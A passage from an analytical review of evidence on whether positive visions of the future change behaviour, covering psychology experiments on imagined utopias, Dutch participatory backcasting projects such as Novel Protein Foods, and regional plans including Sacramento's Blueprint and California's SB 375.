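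These estimates depend on an assumption that random assignment doesn't guarantee, because the researchers randomly assigned the futures people imagined, not their feelings. People who care a lot about the climate are probably both more afraid and more willing to protest. If so, calming them might not make them less willing. Comparing the groups' averages doesn't require this assumption. The good future came out ahead of the bad one in the first experiment and behind it in the second, and both differences could be due to chance. On this evidence, a positive vision has no clear advantage over a warning, or even over asking people to think about the problem as it is.

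### Green futures and high-tech futures

In the experiments so far, participants mostly made up their own futures. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues wrote the futures themselves and compared a "Green" utopia with a "Sci-Fi" one. The Green city had clean energy, protected habitats and just enough for everybody. In the Sci-Fi city, robots and computers met almost every need and everyone was rich. A comparison group described an ordinary day.

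The first experiment, with 124 people, found no overall difference between the three groups in their desire to change society. It also included one of the few measures of what people did. Each participant received a $1 bonus and could give some of it to charity. People who imagined the Green city were no more likely to give than those who imagined the Sci-Fi one. Among those who imagined the Green city, people who liked it more were more likely to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, while there was no such link for the Sci-Fi city. Fernando and colleagues treat this as a sign that the Green vision led to action. But people who already care about nature will tend to like a green future and to give to a nature charity, so the same pattern would appear even if the vision had no effect.

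A second experiment, with 288 people, gave clearer results. People who imagined the Green city were more willing to act for the environment than a comparison group who described an ordinary day, by about 0.42 standard deviations. People who imagined the Sci-Fi city were no more willing than the comparison group. They also cared no more about improving the economy, where a high-tech vision might have been expected to help.

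The Green city probably motivated participants more than the Sci-Fi one because they thought ordinary people could do more to bring it about. In their 2019 review, Fernando and colleagues add that many people assume technology will advance anyway and that experts will take care of it. If so, a vision of advanced technology gives most readers nothing to do. But the Green city may also have done better because participants liked it much more, or because most of the questions were about the environment. Fernando and colleagues suggest that questions about studying or funding particular technologies might have been a fairer test of the Sci-Fi vision.

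Bosone, Thiriot and colleagues (2024), in *Visioning Sustainable Futures*, came closer to comparing two technological paths to the same goal. They gave 300 people in France either nothing to read or one of two descriptions of a decarbonised society in 2050, each about 370 words long and adapted from scenarios by ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. In one, people had changed how they lived and consumed less, while in the other they relied on green technology.

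Both visions raised readers' intentions to adopt greener habits by around 0.7 standard deviations, the largest difference in any of these comparisons with people who read no vision. Intentions to act collectively rose by about 0.55 standard deviations. Readers also found a low-carbon world easier to imagine and more desirable, though not significantly more plausible.

Bosone and colleagues had expected the green-technology vision to do more than the other to raise intentions to use technology, such as buying an electric car. But the two visions had practically the same effect on every kind of intention, so readers became keener on green behaviour in general rather than on the particular route they had read about. This is weak evidence against the idea that the content of a vision steers people towards one technology over another. It may also mean that the content hardly mattered. Because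 the comparison group read nothing, any cheerful account of the future might have worked as well, as the researchers acknowledge.

The effect also depended heavily on the reader. Among people who did not see themselves as environmentally friendly, the visions had no detectable effect on any kind of intention. Among those who saw climate change as a distant problem, they had no detectable effect on intentions about individual habits or collective action. Bosone and colleagues had expected committed environmentalists to have strong intentions with or without a vision, but the visions affected them most. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a review by Kashima, raises the worse possibility that utopian thinking makes some people more engaged with society and others less.

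The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, in stated intentions between people who were exposed to a positive vision and those who were not. Most of the figures come from simple arithmetic on the published averages.

| Experiment | Vision | Compared with | Gap | Clearer than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and colleagues, 201 people | Own ideal society | No task | 0.34 | Yes |
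| Fernando and colleagues, 124 people | Green city | Describing an ordinary day | 0.28 | No |
| Fernando and colleagues, 288 people | Green city | Describing an ordinary day | 0.42 | Yes |
| Fernando and colleagues, 288 people | Sci-Fi city | Describing an ordinary day | −0.05 | No |
| Daysh and colleagues, 413 people | Climate problem solved | No task | 0.32 | Yes |
| Daysh and colleagues, 444 people | Climate problem solved | No task | 0.19 | No |
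| Daysh and colleagues, 444 people | Climate problem solved | Writing about the climate now | −0.22 | No |
| Bosone and colleagues, 300 people | Low-carbon France | Reading nothing | About 0.7 | Yes |

Only one comparison tested a vision of a solved problem against people who had spent the same time on the same problem, and it gave the only negative result for such a vision. Some of the apparent effect of visions may therefore come from paying attention to an issue just before answering questions about it. But in the 2018 experiment with five groups, people who described their present society were no keener to change it than people who described an ordinary day, while those who imagined a utopia were keener than both. Attention probably explains more of the effect for visions about the climate, which already frightens many people, than for visions about society in general.

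### Leaders who describe a goal

Advocates of positive visions often cite business, where a leader's vision is supposed to improve performance. Much of the research follows real firms, whose leaders choose their own visions, so it can't easily separate the effect of a good vision from that of a good leader. Shelley Kirkpatrick and Edwin Locke avoided this problem in a 1996 laboratory experiment. They had 282 students do a simulated production job under actors playing the manager, and varied whether the manager described a vision focused on high quality, whether the manager gave practical cues about how to do the work, and how charismatic the manager seemed.

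The vision improved many of the students' attitudes but had only a weak effect on the quality of what they made, while practical cues improved both quality and quantity. This is one of the few studies in this literature in which people made something. But the job was short and the company was pretend, and a manager who can say exactly how to do the work is in a very different position from someone describing a technology that nobody has built yet.

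In a doctoral thesis, *Vision thinking and motivation for collective change*, Love (2022) examined what happens when followers develop the vision themselves. Across six experiments, some with groups who met face to face, and a survey inside a state government department, Love linked this "vision thinking" to greater motivation to act together. It could make something people had thought impossible seem more possible, and this effect lasted while they assessed whether it could be done. It also helped people feel part of a group. People found it harder to engage when the imagined future threatened them or clashed with their beliefs. This fits the French result and suggests that a vision will have the least effect on the opponents its supporters most want to persuade.

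### From intentions to technology

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's stated intentions within minutes of the task. Bosone and colleagues point out that people with strong green intentions do not always change their behaviour. Where researchers measured something more concrete, the effects were mixed. The bicycle video with the extra nine seconds led to better promotional plans, the factory vision barely improved the product, and the Green city did not raise donations overall. Nobody went back weeks later to check whether participants had joined a group, written to a councillor or bought an electric car.

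Participants may also have guessed which answers the researchers wanted, because they were asked about petitions just after spending five minutes describing a wonderful low-carbon world.

Another problem is that people who dislike the task can drop out. Bleh, Masson and colleagues tracked this unusually carefully in *The vision approach to social change*, which reports three German and Austrian experiments with over 3,200 participants. In the first, about 30% of those asked to imagine an ideal society dropped out, compared with 15% of those asked only to describe a typical day. A group that has lost its most reluctant members may look more motivated even if the vision had no effect. The researchers found no sign that this had distorted their results, and in later experiments they reduced the problem by giving everyone a similar writing task before assigning them to groups. They also judged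 that about a fifth of the participants had not properly engaged with the task, which would tend to hide a real effect.

Even a solid effect on intentions would not show that positive visions affect technology. Most participants were students or members of online panels, and very few can have had any say in what a laboratory studies or a utility builds. Members of the public can vote, protest and shop, and if enough of them do, they might change what companies make. But the theories of promises and guiding images are about funders and engineers, and the theory of coordination is about whether a firm becomes confident enough in its partners to invest. We can't infer whether a firm would invest from a rise of a third of a standard deviation in people's willingness to sign a petition. A more relevant experiment would randomly assign investors or design teams to receive different visions, a well-made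 warning or a plain description of the problem, and check some months later what they had funded or designed.

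## Follow-up studies of backcasting projects

Backcasting projects bring together research directors, civil servants, company managers and campaigners, people whom the psychologists' experiments mostly missed, sometimes for several years. Nobody can assign ministries to such projects at random, so the best evidence comes from researchers who went back years later to see what had happened.

### From energy analysis to workshops

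In Robinson's original method, which did not involve workshops, an analyst modelled the economy of a future year, worked out an energy demand that fitted it, and then looked for policies that could lead there. Quist recounts that this formalized Lovins's practice of reasoning backwards from a preferred energy system. In a 1990 paper, Robinson extended the procedure to sustainability in general. The analyst sets objectives and targets, describes the present system and its material flows, and lists the outside conditions the study takes for granted. The analyst then constructs scenarios, assesses their social, economic and environmental consequences, and revises any scenarios that are physically inconsistent.

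The Swedish researchers Höjer and Mattsson later suggested making a forecast first, and backcasting only if the forecast shows that the desired future is unlikely to arrive by itself. This would also help anyone who evaluates the project afterwards, because the forecast records in advance what was expected to happen without the project.

Dutch officials began the shift towards involving stakeholders in backcasting when they started the Sustainable Technology Development programme in January 1993, with the support of five ministries. Its staff borrowed backcasting from Sweden and set a goal called "factor 20". They derived it from a formula in which environmental impact equals population times average wealth times the impact of each unit of wealth. If population doubles, average wealth grows fivefold and total impact has to halve, the impact per unit of wealth must fall to 1/(2 × 5 × 2), or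 a twentieth, of its old level. Leo Jansen, who ran the programme, told Quist that the number was partly a metaphor.

### Five steps and a substitute for pork

Quist compared four versions of backcasting and reduced them to five steps. The programme's Novel Protein Foods project, which looked for meat substitutes between 1993 and 1996, shows what people do at each step.

1. Analyse the problem. Dutch livestock farming polluted soil and water with manure, and it turned plant protein into meat inefficiently. The organisers wanted foods with a twentieth of the environmental burden of pork that would still appeal to shoppers and producers.
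2. Develop a vision. The idea began in 1992 as meat grown from animal tissue in a laboratory. It became a vision in which new protein foods would replace 5% of Dutch meat consumption by 2005 and 40% by 2035, mainly as ingredients in foods such as burgers, pizzas and soups.
3. Look back from the vision. Researchers asked what would have to change for it to come true. The answers included better food technology, new supply chains, a smaller meat industry and a different attitude to meat.
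4. Work out the details and an agenda. Consultants had listed 15 categories of protein source and technology. The researchers dropped laboratory-grown tissue, partly because it needed too much energy, and narrowed the rest down to 18 foods and then to seven. They estimated that these would be 10 to 30 times less damaging than pork. The project team then drew up seven groups of activities, ranging from consumer research to rules that would help the new industry grow and the meat industry shrink.
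5. Embed the results. The team looked for companies, laboratories and officials who would carry out the agenda.

In practice the steps overlapped. The basic idea for a solution came before much of the analysis, and the researchers planned the route to 2035 partly by looking forward from the present. Quist found it hard to tell afterwards which parts of the plan came from reasoning backwards. He calls backward reasoning the least developed element of backcasting, although it gives the approach its name. Even a very successful project would therefore be weak evidence that backward reasoning works, because the success might equally come from influential people spending two years and a lot of money on one topic.

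The vision was also less radical than "factor 20" suggests. If foods with a twentieth of meat's burden replaced 40% of meat, the combined burden of meat and its substitutes would fall to 0.6 + 0.4/20 = 0.62 of its old level, a cut of 38% rather than 95%.

### Three projects, years later

Quist found about 25 Dutch backcasting projects with broad participation and chose three that dealt with food or farming. One was the protein project. Multiple Sustainable Land-use combined farming with nature, recreation and water management in the Winterswijk region, and Sustainable Household Nutrition explored how households might feed themselves sustainably by 2040. He did his interviews in 2004 and 2005, about eight years after the protein and land-use projects ended and five years after the household project did. He looked for follow-up, meaning activities that continued a project directly, and spin-off,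 meaning activities that it had partly influenced.

| | Protein foods | Land use | Household nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1993–1996 | 1994–1997 | 1998–2000 |
| Budget | About €2 million | About €2 million | About €200,000 |
| People taking part | 100–150 | 100–150 | 40–50 |
| Backing from top officials and managers | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Vision champions" | Two | Two | None |
| Visions studied | One | One | Three |
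| Main aim | Getting results used | Getting results used | Developing the method |
| Largest later cluster of activity | €5–10 million | €5–10 million | Under €100,000 |

The protein project led to Profetas, a research programme that ran from 1999 to 2004 and involved nearly 50 people. Companies spent more. The ingredients maker DSM worked on a protein made from mould, and the caterer Sodexho tried out meat substitutes in its canteens. In 2005 the dairy company Campina launched a substitute called Valess with a €3 million marketing campaign. The Ministry of the Environment promoted meat substitutes for a while and helped pay for public events about vegetarian food.

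In the Winterswijk region, 50 to 100 organisations and farmers joined a programme that tested and demonstrated ways of combining farming with other uses of land. Planners elsewhere copied the approach to write visions for their own regions, and officials put some of the project's principles into a regional development plan. The land-use project therefore reached at least the third of the four steps from attitudes to technology in use, which is laws and plans.

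Participants in the household project wrote a few proposals for further work, but funders rejected them. The groups behind the proposals broke up, and the three visions faded away.

Quist deliberately picked projects with different amounts of follow-up, so his two successes out of three can't be read as a success rate. In his preliminary rating of the projects on his list, only the protein and land-use projects got the top mark, and several others got a question mark or a minus. He also discloses that he had worked on two of the projects. He was a junior member of the protein project's team, and he carried out the household project, the clearest failure he reports.

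### Was it the vision?

According to the German theory of guiding images, a good vision shows people where to go (guidance) and what to do (orientation). Quist used six indicators to test whether visions that did this better also led to more follow-up.

He assessed guidance by asking whether participants shared a picture of the future, whether people from different fields aligned their work with it, and whether that picture included rules or institutions that did not yet exist. He assessed orientation by asking whether the vision had prompted people to think about the problems it raised, whether it had mobilised people and money, and whether participants coordinated their daily work without central direction. He used documents and interviews to rate each indicator high, moderate or low. The protein and land-use visions scored high on all six. The household visions averaged moderate for guidance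 and low for orientation. He concluded that visions with more guidance and orientation lead to more follow-up.

The scores can't support this conclusion, because they partly measure the budget. His evidence that the protein vision had mobilised resources included the project's own funding from three ministries and three companies. The household participants found their workshops stimulating, but he marked their visions down on this point because they had spent little time on the project. With two workshops and a tenth of the money, the household visions could hardly have scored well, however good they were.

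All three projects scored high on whether the vision contained new rules, the indicator closest to a vision's actual content. Quist noticed this and suggested that any vision of the future would probably do so. The protein vision also got full marks for a shared picture of the future, although few participants shared its central figure of 40%. They agreed on the vaguer idea that the new foods would matter much more in future. Quist gave all these scores when he already had a good idea of which projects had succeeded, so hindsight may have influenced them.

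He lists eleven differences between the two successes and the failure, including money, support from the top, champions, the time participants put in, the number of visions, and how much groups of participants came to agree. All eleven coincide with the difference in outcome, so any one of them might explain it, or several together, or something he didn't list. The household project also had three fewer years to produce results. He accepts that the cases don't allow him to rank these factors. To separate them, someone would have to follow a poorly funded project with an excellent vision, or a well-funded one with a dull vision.

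His test of whether visions should stay fixed or adapt shows another weakness. He proposed both that stable visions lead to more follow-up and that flexible ones do, and remarked that the cases were unlikely to confirm both, but they did. The protein and land-use visions each had a stable core that people adapted to their own purposes. That is plausible, but the adaptations could depart far from the original vision. At Wageningen University, one project on new proteins moved from food for people to feed for fish and calves, because it is hard to persuade people to eat meat substitutes. If this still counts as spin-off from a vision of Dutch people eating less meat, it is hard to say what would count as failure.

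Participants in the household project had the most influence over the content of the visions, but almost nothing came of it. The protein project led to far more activity, even though a handful of interviews and a single meeting with technologists and research directors had largely fixed its course before most people joined. Loeber, who evaluated that project separately, found that people at its later workshops wanted to discuss other options and had no room to do so. This contrast is more persuasive because it goes against what supporters of participation expect, which is usually that people will act on a vision they helped to write. One possible reason for it is that the few people who shaped the protein project controlled laboratories and budgets.

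### What would have happened anyway

Quist did not compare his projects with similar topics or regions that had no vision, but his account is detailed enough to attempt a rough counterfactual for the protein project.

The evidence of influence is strongest for research. In the early 1990s, meat substitutes were not on the Dutch research agenda. In 1995 the board of the Dutch research council, NWO, decided to fund an innovative programme on some environmental issue. A small group of prominent scientists, including Jansen, suggested building on the results of his programme, including the protein foods. The resulting programme, Profetas, was not approved until 1999. Its committee was chaired by Linsen, a former Unilever research director who had managed the protein project. Quist calls Jansen and Linsen the project's two champions. NWO would presumably have funded environmental research without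 the project, but it would probably have chosen a different subject. Quist also found no comparable programme abroad, which is the closest the study comes to a comparison group.

The case is much weaker for products. Dutch supermarket sales of meat substitutes were already rising before the project began, partly because shoppers worried about animal welfare and livestock diseases. Foreign food companies were investing in substitutes without any Dutch vision. Campina staff had attended some of the project's workshops, but Quist counts the company's arrival both as an outside event that helped the follow-up and as an example of the project's wider effects, and it can hardly be both. Campina's Valess also contains milk protein, whereas the vision was about non-animal protein.

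Unilever, which had helped pay for the project, told Quist that it did not see itself as a producer of vegetable protein foods. In 2018 it bought The Vegetarian Butcher, a Dutch brand of meat substitutes, but by then 22 years had passed and the world market had changed so much that the purchase is not evidence of a delayed effect of the project.

The land-use case has a similar problem. Planners used elements of the Winterswijk approach in the Noordwaard, where the government expected to spend around €300 million on combining farming with nature and occasional flooding. But the money was mainly for flood protection, and the government would have had to do something similar even without a vision of shared land.

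### Niches, public money and pigs

Even in the two successful cases, Quist found only what he calls niche activities, small areas where people try something new while the wider system carries on. He regards them as possible stepping stones and says they do not guarantee the larger change. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) has the subtitle "from vision to niche". His measures could not have detected much more, because they count activities, partners, money and changed rules, not how much meat people ate or how farmers used most of their land.

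Governments supplied the largest share of the resources for follow-up, through research councils, innovation grants and their own budgets. Quist thinks that most of the activities would hardly have happened without this money. Companies spent heavily only once they had decided to bring a product to market. What happened to the household proposals fits Quist's view but doesn't prove it, because funders may have turned them down for being weak.

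The Ministry of Agriculture contributed 400,000 guilders to Profetas, but in 2006 the minister told parliament that the new protein foods had received enough support and that the market could take over. By then, officials at the ministry had become more aware that the foods might compete with meat.

Events outside the projects' control also had large effects. An outbreak of swine fever set back the land-use work. A law to reorganise livestock farming then created openings for mixed land use, but it also pushed farming and nature further apart. In the protein case, a supermarket price war made meat so cheap that DSM postponed its mould protein. Boekos, the largest Dutch producer of vegetarian foods, backed Profetas until another company took it over and closed all its non-meat businesses. Two more of the five companies in Profetas left after selling or shutting the relevant parts of their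 business. By contrast, a ban on animal protein in feed after the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis made the Ministry of Agriculture keen on alternative proteins for animals, just as it was losing interest in them for people.

### Transition management and later evaluations

The ministry's retreat illustrates a difficulty that Pesch and Quist (2010) discuss in general terms in *Sustainable innovation backcasting and participatory decision making*. A project needs participants with enough power to change the rules, but those people usually depend most on the existing rules. Pesch and Quist think organisers must balance these two considerations, but give no set method for doing so. They also point out that nobody had yet examined whether backcasting corrects the short-term thinking of normal politics and business, although the hope that it will is one of the main reasons for using it.

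Transition management, a related Dutch method, deals with this difficulty by choosing different participants. Jan Rotmans and colleagues introduced it in 2000, and the Dutch government adopted it for energy policy. Quist, Wittmayer and colleagues explain in *Combining backcasting and transition management in the community arena* that the organisers select 10 to 15 "frontrunners", who take part as individuals and do not represent their employers. The group redefines the problem and agrees on a long-term vision, which normally conflicts with what powerful outsiders want. It then works backwards from the vision to several possible paths and an agenda. Members and their allies run experiments, such as trying a new way to meet an everyday need, and adjust the vision based on what they learn.

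Transition management deliberately keeps several paths open, which is in some tension with the finding that single-vision projects had more follow-up. However, that finding rests on one poorly funded project with three visions. The land-use project began as one of four options, and its organisers developed the others in separate projects. Perhaps a group can consider many futures as long as each has its own backers and budget.

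It is harder to say whether transition management works. Quist and colleagues describe its monitoring as meant more to help participants learn than to judge results. This suits an experimental process, but it doesn't provide the baseline and comparison needed to tell whether Dutch energy would have developed differently without it.

The same researchers are less hopeful about an earlier wave of local visions. After the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, councils in many countries ran "Local Agenda 21" exercises, which ranged from general vision statements to formal action plans. These involved citizens, officials and local groups to an unprecedented degree, but did not get beyond flagship projects. One explanation is that the exercises had no formal power over decisions. Another is that they ignored business, and some organisers avoided disagreements to reach a quick consensus. In Quist's terms, they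 had plenty of participation but little protection or money, much like the household project. They therefore lend some support to his list of factors from outside his three cases.

The most recent comparison, *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning* (Van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues, 2023), covers ten projects in Africa, Europe and North America that used backcasting or visioning to plan for climate change. It assesses each project's inputs and settings, process and methods, results, and impact. Ten cases in different places could in principle separate factors that the three Dutch cases cannot, but all ten had some kind of vision, so there is still no comparison with places that had none. The paper recommends better computer models of the systems concerned, measures that hold up under different conditions, plans that let people switch paths as the climate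 changes, and a larger role for marginal groups. Its last recommendation is to make the results easier to use in practice and in decisions, which was already the fifth step of the Dutch method in the 1990s.

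## City and regional visions compared with what was built

City and regional visions are easier to check than most backcasting projects because they describe what to build and where. Researchers can later compare the visions with building records, but they seldom have. The closest thing to a proper test comes from the Sacramento region of California, which adopted a celebrated vision called the Blueprint in 2004.

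### How Sacramento drew its future

The Sacramento Area Council of Governments (SACOG) brings together 22 cities and six counties. It distributes federal transport money, but Californian law leaves most decisions about land to the cities and counties. According to Eisberg's *Building a Regional Voice* (2007), SACOG's staff began by projecting the region's growth without a vision. They took four years of development approvals, on about 800 parcels, and extended the trend to 2050. In this "base case", the region would urbanise another 661 square miles, and over two-thirds of its homes would be detached houses on large lots, according to SACOG's *Blueprint's Impact on the Region and Residents' Quality of Life* (2010).

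About 5,000 people then took part in 38 workshops. At the local workshops, people at each table put stickers for about 25 kinds of development on a map, and a computer program estimated the effects on driving, air quality and energy use. SACOG used the results to draw up three alternatives to the base case (A). These were B, C and D, ranging from growth at the region's edges (B) to growth in its centre, along public transport routes (D). Participants converged on something close to C. Some complained about having only four options, and Eisberg compares the outcome to Goldilocks, because A was easy to dismiss, B was too sprawling and D was too dense.

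In December 2004, SACOG's board adopted a map and seven principles: compact development, mixed land uses, housing choice, transport choice, use of existing assets such as vacant urban land, conservation of natural resources, and good design. The map more than halved the land to be urbanised, to 304 square miles. Nearly seven in ten new homes would be attached or on small lots, more than twice the existing proportion (Steins 2004, *Sacramento Region Blueprint Published*).

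About 80 of 144 elected officials from the region came to a summit, where 85% of those present thought the Blueprint would be good for residents. Eisberg suggests that people agreed readily partly because few would oppose something like good design, and partly because participants already favoured this kind of planning. Elk Grove and El Dorado County, which were planning conventional suburbs at the time, did not take part. SACOG had no clear strategy for putting the vision into practice.

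### Where the houses went

Allred and Chakraborty (2015), in *Do Local Development Outcomes Follow Voluntary Regional Plans?*, rated the region's neighbourhoods on how well they met the Blueprint's principles. They then checked whether the homes built from 2004 to 2011 had mostly gone to highly rated neighbourhoods, and whether those neighbourhoods had done better than in 2001 to 2003, before the plan.

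The neighbourhoods that best met the principles did not get most of the new housing, and they got less of it than before. But neighbourhoods that did well on transport choice, housing choice or use of existing assets received a larger share of new homes after 2004. Allred and Chakraborty think that compact development may be a political liability for many local governments, while other principles have broader support.

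Some cities and counties also followed the plan more than others. In a doctoral thesis, *Examining the effectiveness of voluntary coordination among local governments*, Allred (2013) studied four of them and found that they followed only parts of the plan, depending on their finances, legal constraints, residents' objections to building nearby, and how much their leaders wanted growth.

The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Local development often at odds with regional land use plans, experts say* explains that cities in the region compete for growth, so they can see a plan that favours building inside existing towns as a threat. Their problem differs from that of the two hydrogen firms, each of which wanted to invest if the other did. Suppose a new subdivision on the edge of a city brings the city 5 in tax revenue but costs the region 8 in traffic and lost farmland, spread equally over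 28 local governments. The city bears only about 0.3 of that cost, so approving the subdivision leaves it 4.7 better off, whatever the others do. If all 28 approve one, each gains 5, bears 8, and is 3 worse off. Convincing every city that its neighbours will hold back does not help, because each still gains by approving its own subdivision. A binding rule would solve the problem, as would funding that depends on following the plan. The Blueprint had no binding rules and little such funding.

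### What the comparison could not separate

Allred and Chakraborty used census tracts, which are subdivisions of counties, as stand-ins for neighbourhoods, and they acknowledge that this may be a problem. Tracts at the edge of a city can be very large, so a well-planned village may lie in a tract that rates badly because of what surrounds the village. The ratings also describe the location rather than the new homes. If builders put up terraces instead of detached houses on the same edge-of-town site, the region would have moved towards the Blueprint, but the change might not have shown up in the study's results.

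Timing is a bigger problem, because the "after" period starts in the year the region adopted the plan. According to SACOG's *2025 Blueprint* (2025), local governments had planned many of the outlying communities in the late 1990s and early 2000s, so homes built there in 2005 often came from decisions that the plan could not have influenced. The housing market then collapsed, which could distort even a comparison of shares, since lenders and builders do not pull back equally from every kind of site.

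The study also had no control region. Suppose that highly rated neighbourhoods' share of new homes fell from 30% to 25% in Sacramento, but from 30% to 15% in a similar region without a vision. The Blueprint would then look like a success, although Sacramento's figures alone would suggest failure. If the share in the other region had stayed at 30%, the Blueprint would look ineffective or harmful. The base case cannot replace a control region, because it extended recent trends, but house prices and an ageing population were already shifting demand towards smaller homes. A clean comparison within California would have been hard to find, because the state was soon paying for similar exercises, and sixteen regional governments took part in 2006 and 2007.

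Later figures look much better for the Blueprint. The table gives SACOG's breakdown of completed homes by type. Rural houses make up the rest.

| Years | Large lots | Small lots | Attached | Small lots and attached together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 61% | 16% | 18% | 34% |
| 2008–2015 | 45% | 24% | 24% | 48% |
| 2016–2019 | 42% | 35% | 17% | 52% |
| 2020–2023 | 37% | 33% | 25% | 58% |

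The region has moved about two-thirds of the way from 34% to the Blueprint's target of nearly 70%. SACOG reports that builders completed 10,827 homes a year from 2020 to 2024, slightly more than the regional plan assumed, so the housing slump doesn't explain the latest figure. But SACOG also says that market and demographic shifts "facilitated" the trend, and mentions smaller households and worries about affordability. Some of the recent growth is in small second homes on existing plots, which became legal in 2017 and made up over 5% of permits by 2023. Without figures from elsewhere, it is impossible to say how much the Blueprint added.

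The location of new homes also improved, at least by SACOG's categories. In 2016 its chief executive, Mike McKeever, expected new suburbs on open land to "still predominate", though perhaps not by much (Brasuell, 2016, *Sacramento Region Approves New Transportation Plan*). From 2020 to 2023, about 65% of new homes went to existing cities, suburbs and towns. However, only 19% went to town centres and main corridors, well short of the current plan's target of 40%. Twenty years after the Blueprint, local plans still allow seven times as much housing as SACOG expects the region to need by 2050. The outlying sites alone have room for nearly 400,000 homes, about 110,000 more than the whole region's projected need.

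### Atlanta's Vision 2020

Sacramento's project produced a map, but an earlier one in the Atlanta region, Vision 2020, did not produce a plan capable of achieving its vision, according to Helling's *Collaborative Visioning* (1998). Vision 2020 brought together people from across the region to try to agree on a shared future, and it was very effective at getting them to talk to each other about regional issues. But it cost $4.4 million, and its list of proposed actions had few clearly significant results in the short term.

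Helling blames three features of the project. The organisers set objectives for the process instead of its outcome, so the project could meet its objectives without changing anything in the region. They required consensus but had no means of getting people to compromise, which presumably made it hard to settle anything controversial. They also played down planning expertise and technical information without substituting another standard of accuracy or source of public credibility. Helling recommends that organisers of similar projects publicly discuss seven questions before committing money, including how they will measure achievement, what else the money could do, and what the project will add to ordinary planning.

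Sacramento is a rough test of this diagnosis. SACOG had detailed data on the region's land, a model that showed participants the consequences of their choices, and measurable targets, which dealt with two of Helling's three problems. But like Atlanta, it had no way to make reluctant governments compromise. It got further than Atlanta, producing an agreed map and a transport plan based on it, but most of the housing built in the first seven years was not where the map had put it. This fits Helling's account, though Atlanta's project might also have had effects later, since a contact made at a workshop can take years to matter.

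### A state copies the idea

The Blueprint had a clearer effect on lawmakers than on builders. California passed SB 375 in 2008, and some of the law's principles came from Sacramento's planning, according to CP&DR's *Sacramento Region SCS Builds on Tradition of Blueprint Planning*. Darrell Steinberg, a state senator from Sacramento, sponsored the bill. Planetizen's *California Needs To Follow Sacramento's Regional Planning Model* described an early version that would have withheld some transport money from regions without plans to discourage sprawl.

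Under the law, the state's air board gives each of 18 regions a target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions from cars and light trucks. Each region then writes a strategy for housing, land use and transport, and the board decides whether the strategy would meet the target if carried out. The strategies do not regulate land use, and no one, including cities and counties, has to carry them out.

Every region has written its strategy. A region that cannot find a way to meet its target has to write a fallback plan, and none has ever needed one, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1087* (2026), an analysis of a bill to reform the law. Every region was therefore on course on paper, but emissions per person from driving rose, and it is unlikely that any region met its 2020 target, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1087* (2026), an analysis of the same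 bill. The air board concluded that "even well-made plans too often remain just that – plans", as quoted in Smith's *Sustainable Communities Strategies get transit perspective in plans for action*.

Driving might have risen even more without the strategies, but California has no region without one for comparison, because the 18 regions contain nearly all its people. The timing gives little reason to think the strategies reduced driving. Driving and emissions fell from 2008 to 2012, during and just after the recession, when most strategies were new or unfinished, and then rose until the pandemic.

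*What Tackles Vehicle GHG Emissions in California* (Zandiatashbar, Alexander and Tatarevic, 2025) compares cities instead. It measures how commuting without a car changed between 2010 and 2019 in 6,513 small census areas across 20 cities. For each of two dozen policies, it records whether the policy was in the city's climate plan and whether it was also in the region's strategy. Where city and region both planned "climate-friendly infrastructure", such as better public transport and more trees, non-car commuting rose by about 7% more. For most other policies, such as parking rules and public education, having the policy in the city's plan predicted the change better than agreement between city and region did.

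These results are shaky. The policies vary only between 20 cities, so treating thousands of areas within them as separate observations can make chance differences look like real effects. The study ranks policies by t-values, which depend on how precisely a model estimates an effect as well as on how large the effect is. Its headline figure, a 20% rise in non-car commuting, is the model's constant, its prediction when every other factor equals zero, so it does not measure the effect of any plan. The study also attributes part of the gain from shared infrastructure plans to trees, but it found that shared plans for urban forests were associated with significantly less progress. And cities whose residents were already giving up their cars may write greener plans. The study is therefore poor evidence either way on whether regional visions cut driving.

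The strategies are also expensive. The Los Angeles region spent about $20 million on its 2024 version, and the state's 309-day review changed no project or investment, according to SCAG's *SB 1087 Advances Collaborative Effort to Modernize California's Sustainable Communities Strategies Program*. The senator who wrote the reform bill called the planning process a "compliance exercise". SACOG co-sponsored the bill, which became law in September 2026. Regions now write a strategy every eight years instead of every four, with a progress report in between, and the state limits certain public transport funds to activities consistent with the strategies, according to CalMatters' *SB 1087* (2026). The funding limit is closer to the remedy in the subdivision example, because it makes some money depend on the vision.

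England had a similar combination of compulsory visions and voluntary action. From 2000 to 2015, the law required every council to agree a long-term vision for its area with local partners (Thomson 2018, *A Utopic Method for English Place-Shaping Visions*). The government never made clear what form a vision should take or how it should work. Most councils wrote a short, generic description of the place they wanted, and they legally had to take account of it only when preparing development plans. Later work by councils and their partners often had little to do with the vision.

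### Visions with law or railways behind them

Copenhagen's Finger Plan is the usual example of a regional vision that worked. In 1947, a regional planning office published a sketch of the city as a hand, with suburbs along the railway lines as fingers and green wedges between them. The city still has roughly that shape on a map. The sketch had no legal force, but a 1949 law let the authorities decide which land could be developed. Since 2007, a national directive has bound the municipalities around Copenhagen to the plan. Large offices, for example, generally have to be within 600 metres of a station.

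Copenhagen's first electric suburban trains ran in 1934, however, and suburbs tend to follow railways even without a plan. The green wedges are better evidence of influence, because developers would normally want open land so close to a capital. Legal controls kept builders out, but the vision probably affected which land was protected. Without it, Denmark might have chosen a ring of countryside, as Britain did around London. The vision seems to have steered building by guiding how the government used legal powers it was willing to enforce. Nobody can know how Copenhagen would have grown with the same laws and trains but without the vision.

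Envision Utah, which began in 1997 in the area around Salt Lake City, is more like the Blueprint. It also offered the public four scenarios, favoured compact towns and public transport, and had no power over land use. In 2000, voters in three counties approved a sales tax for public transport, although voters in Salt Lake County had rejected one in 1992. The vision may have persuaded them, or they may have liked the region's first light rail line, which began construction in 1997 and opened in 1999. No study like Allred and Chakraborty's seems to exist for Utah, and the common claim that Envision Utah changed how the region grew rests mainly on sequences of events like this one.

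### Judging plans by how people use them

Defenders of regional visions can reply that all these comparisons apply the wrong test. The planning theorist Andreas Faludi and others distinguish a strategic plan's conformity, meaning whether the world came to match it, from its performance, meaning whether later decision-makers used it to think through their choices. On this view, a regional vision is more like advice than a blueprint, and an official who consults it and departs from it for good reasons has used it well.

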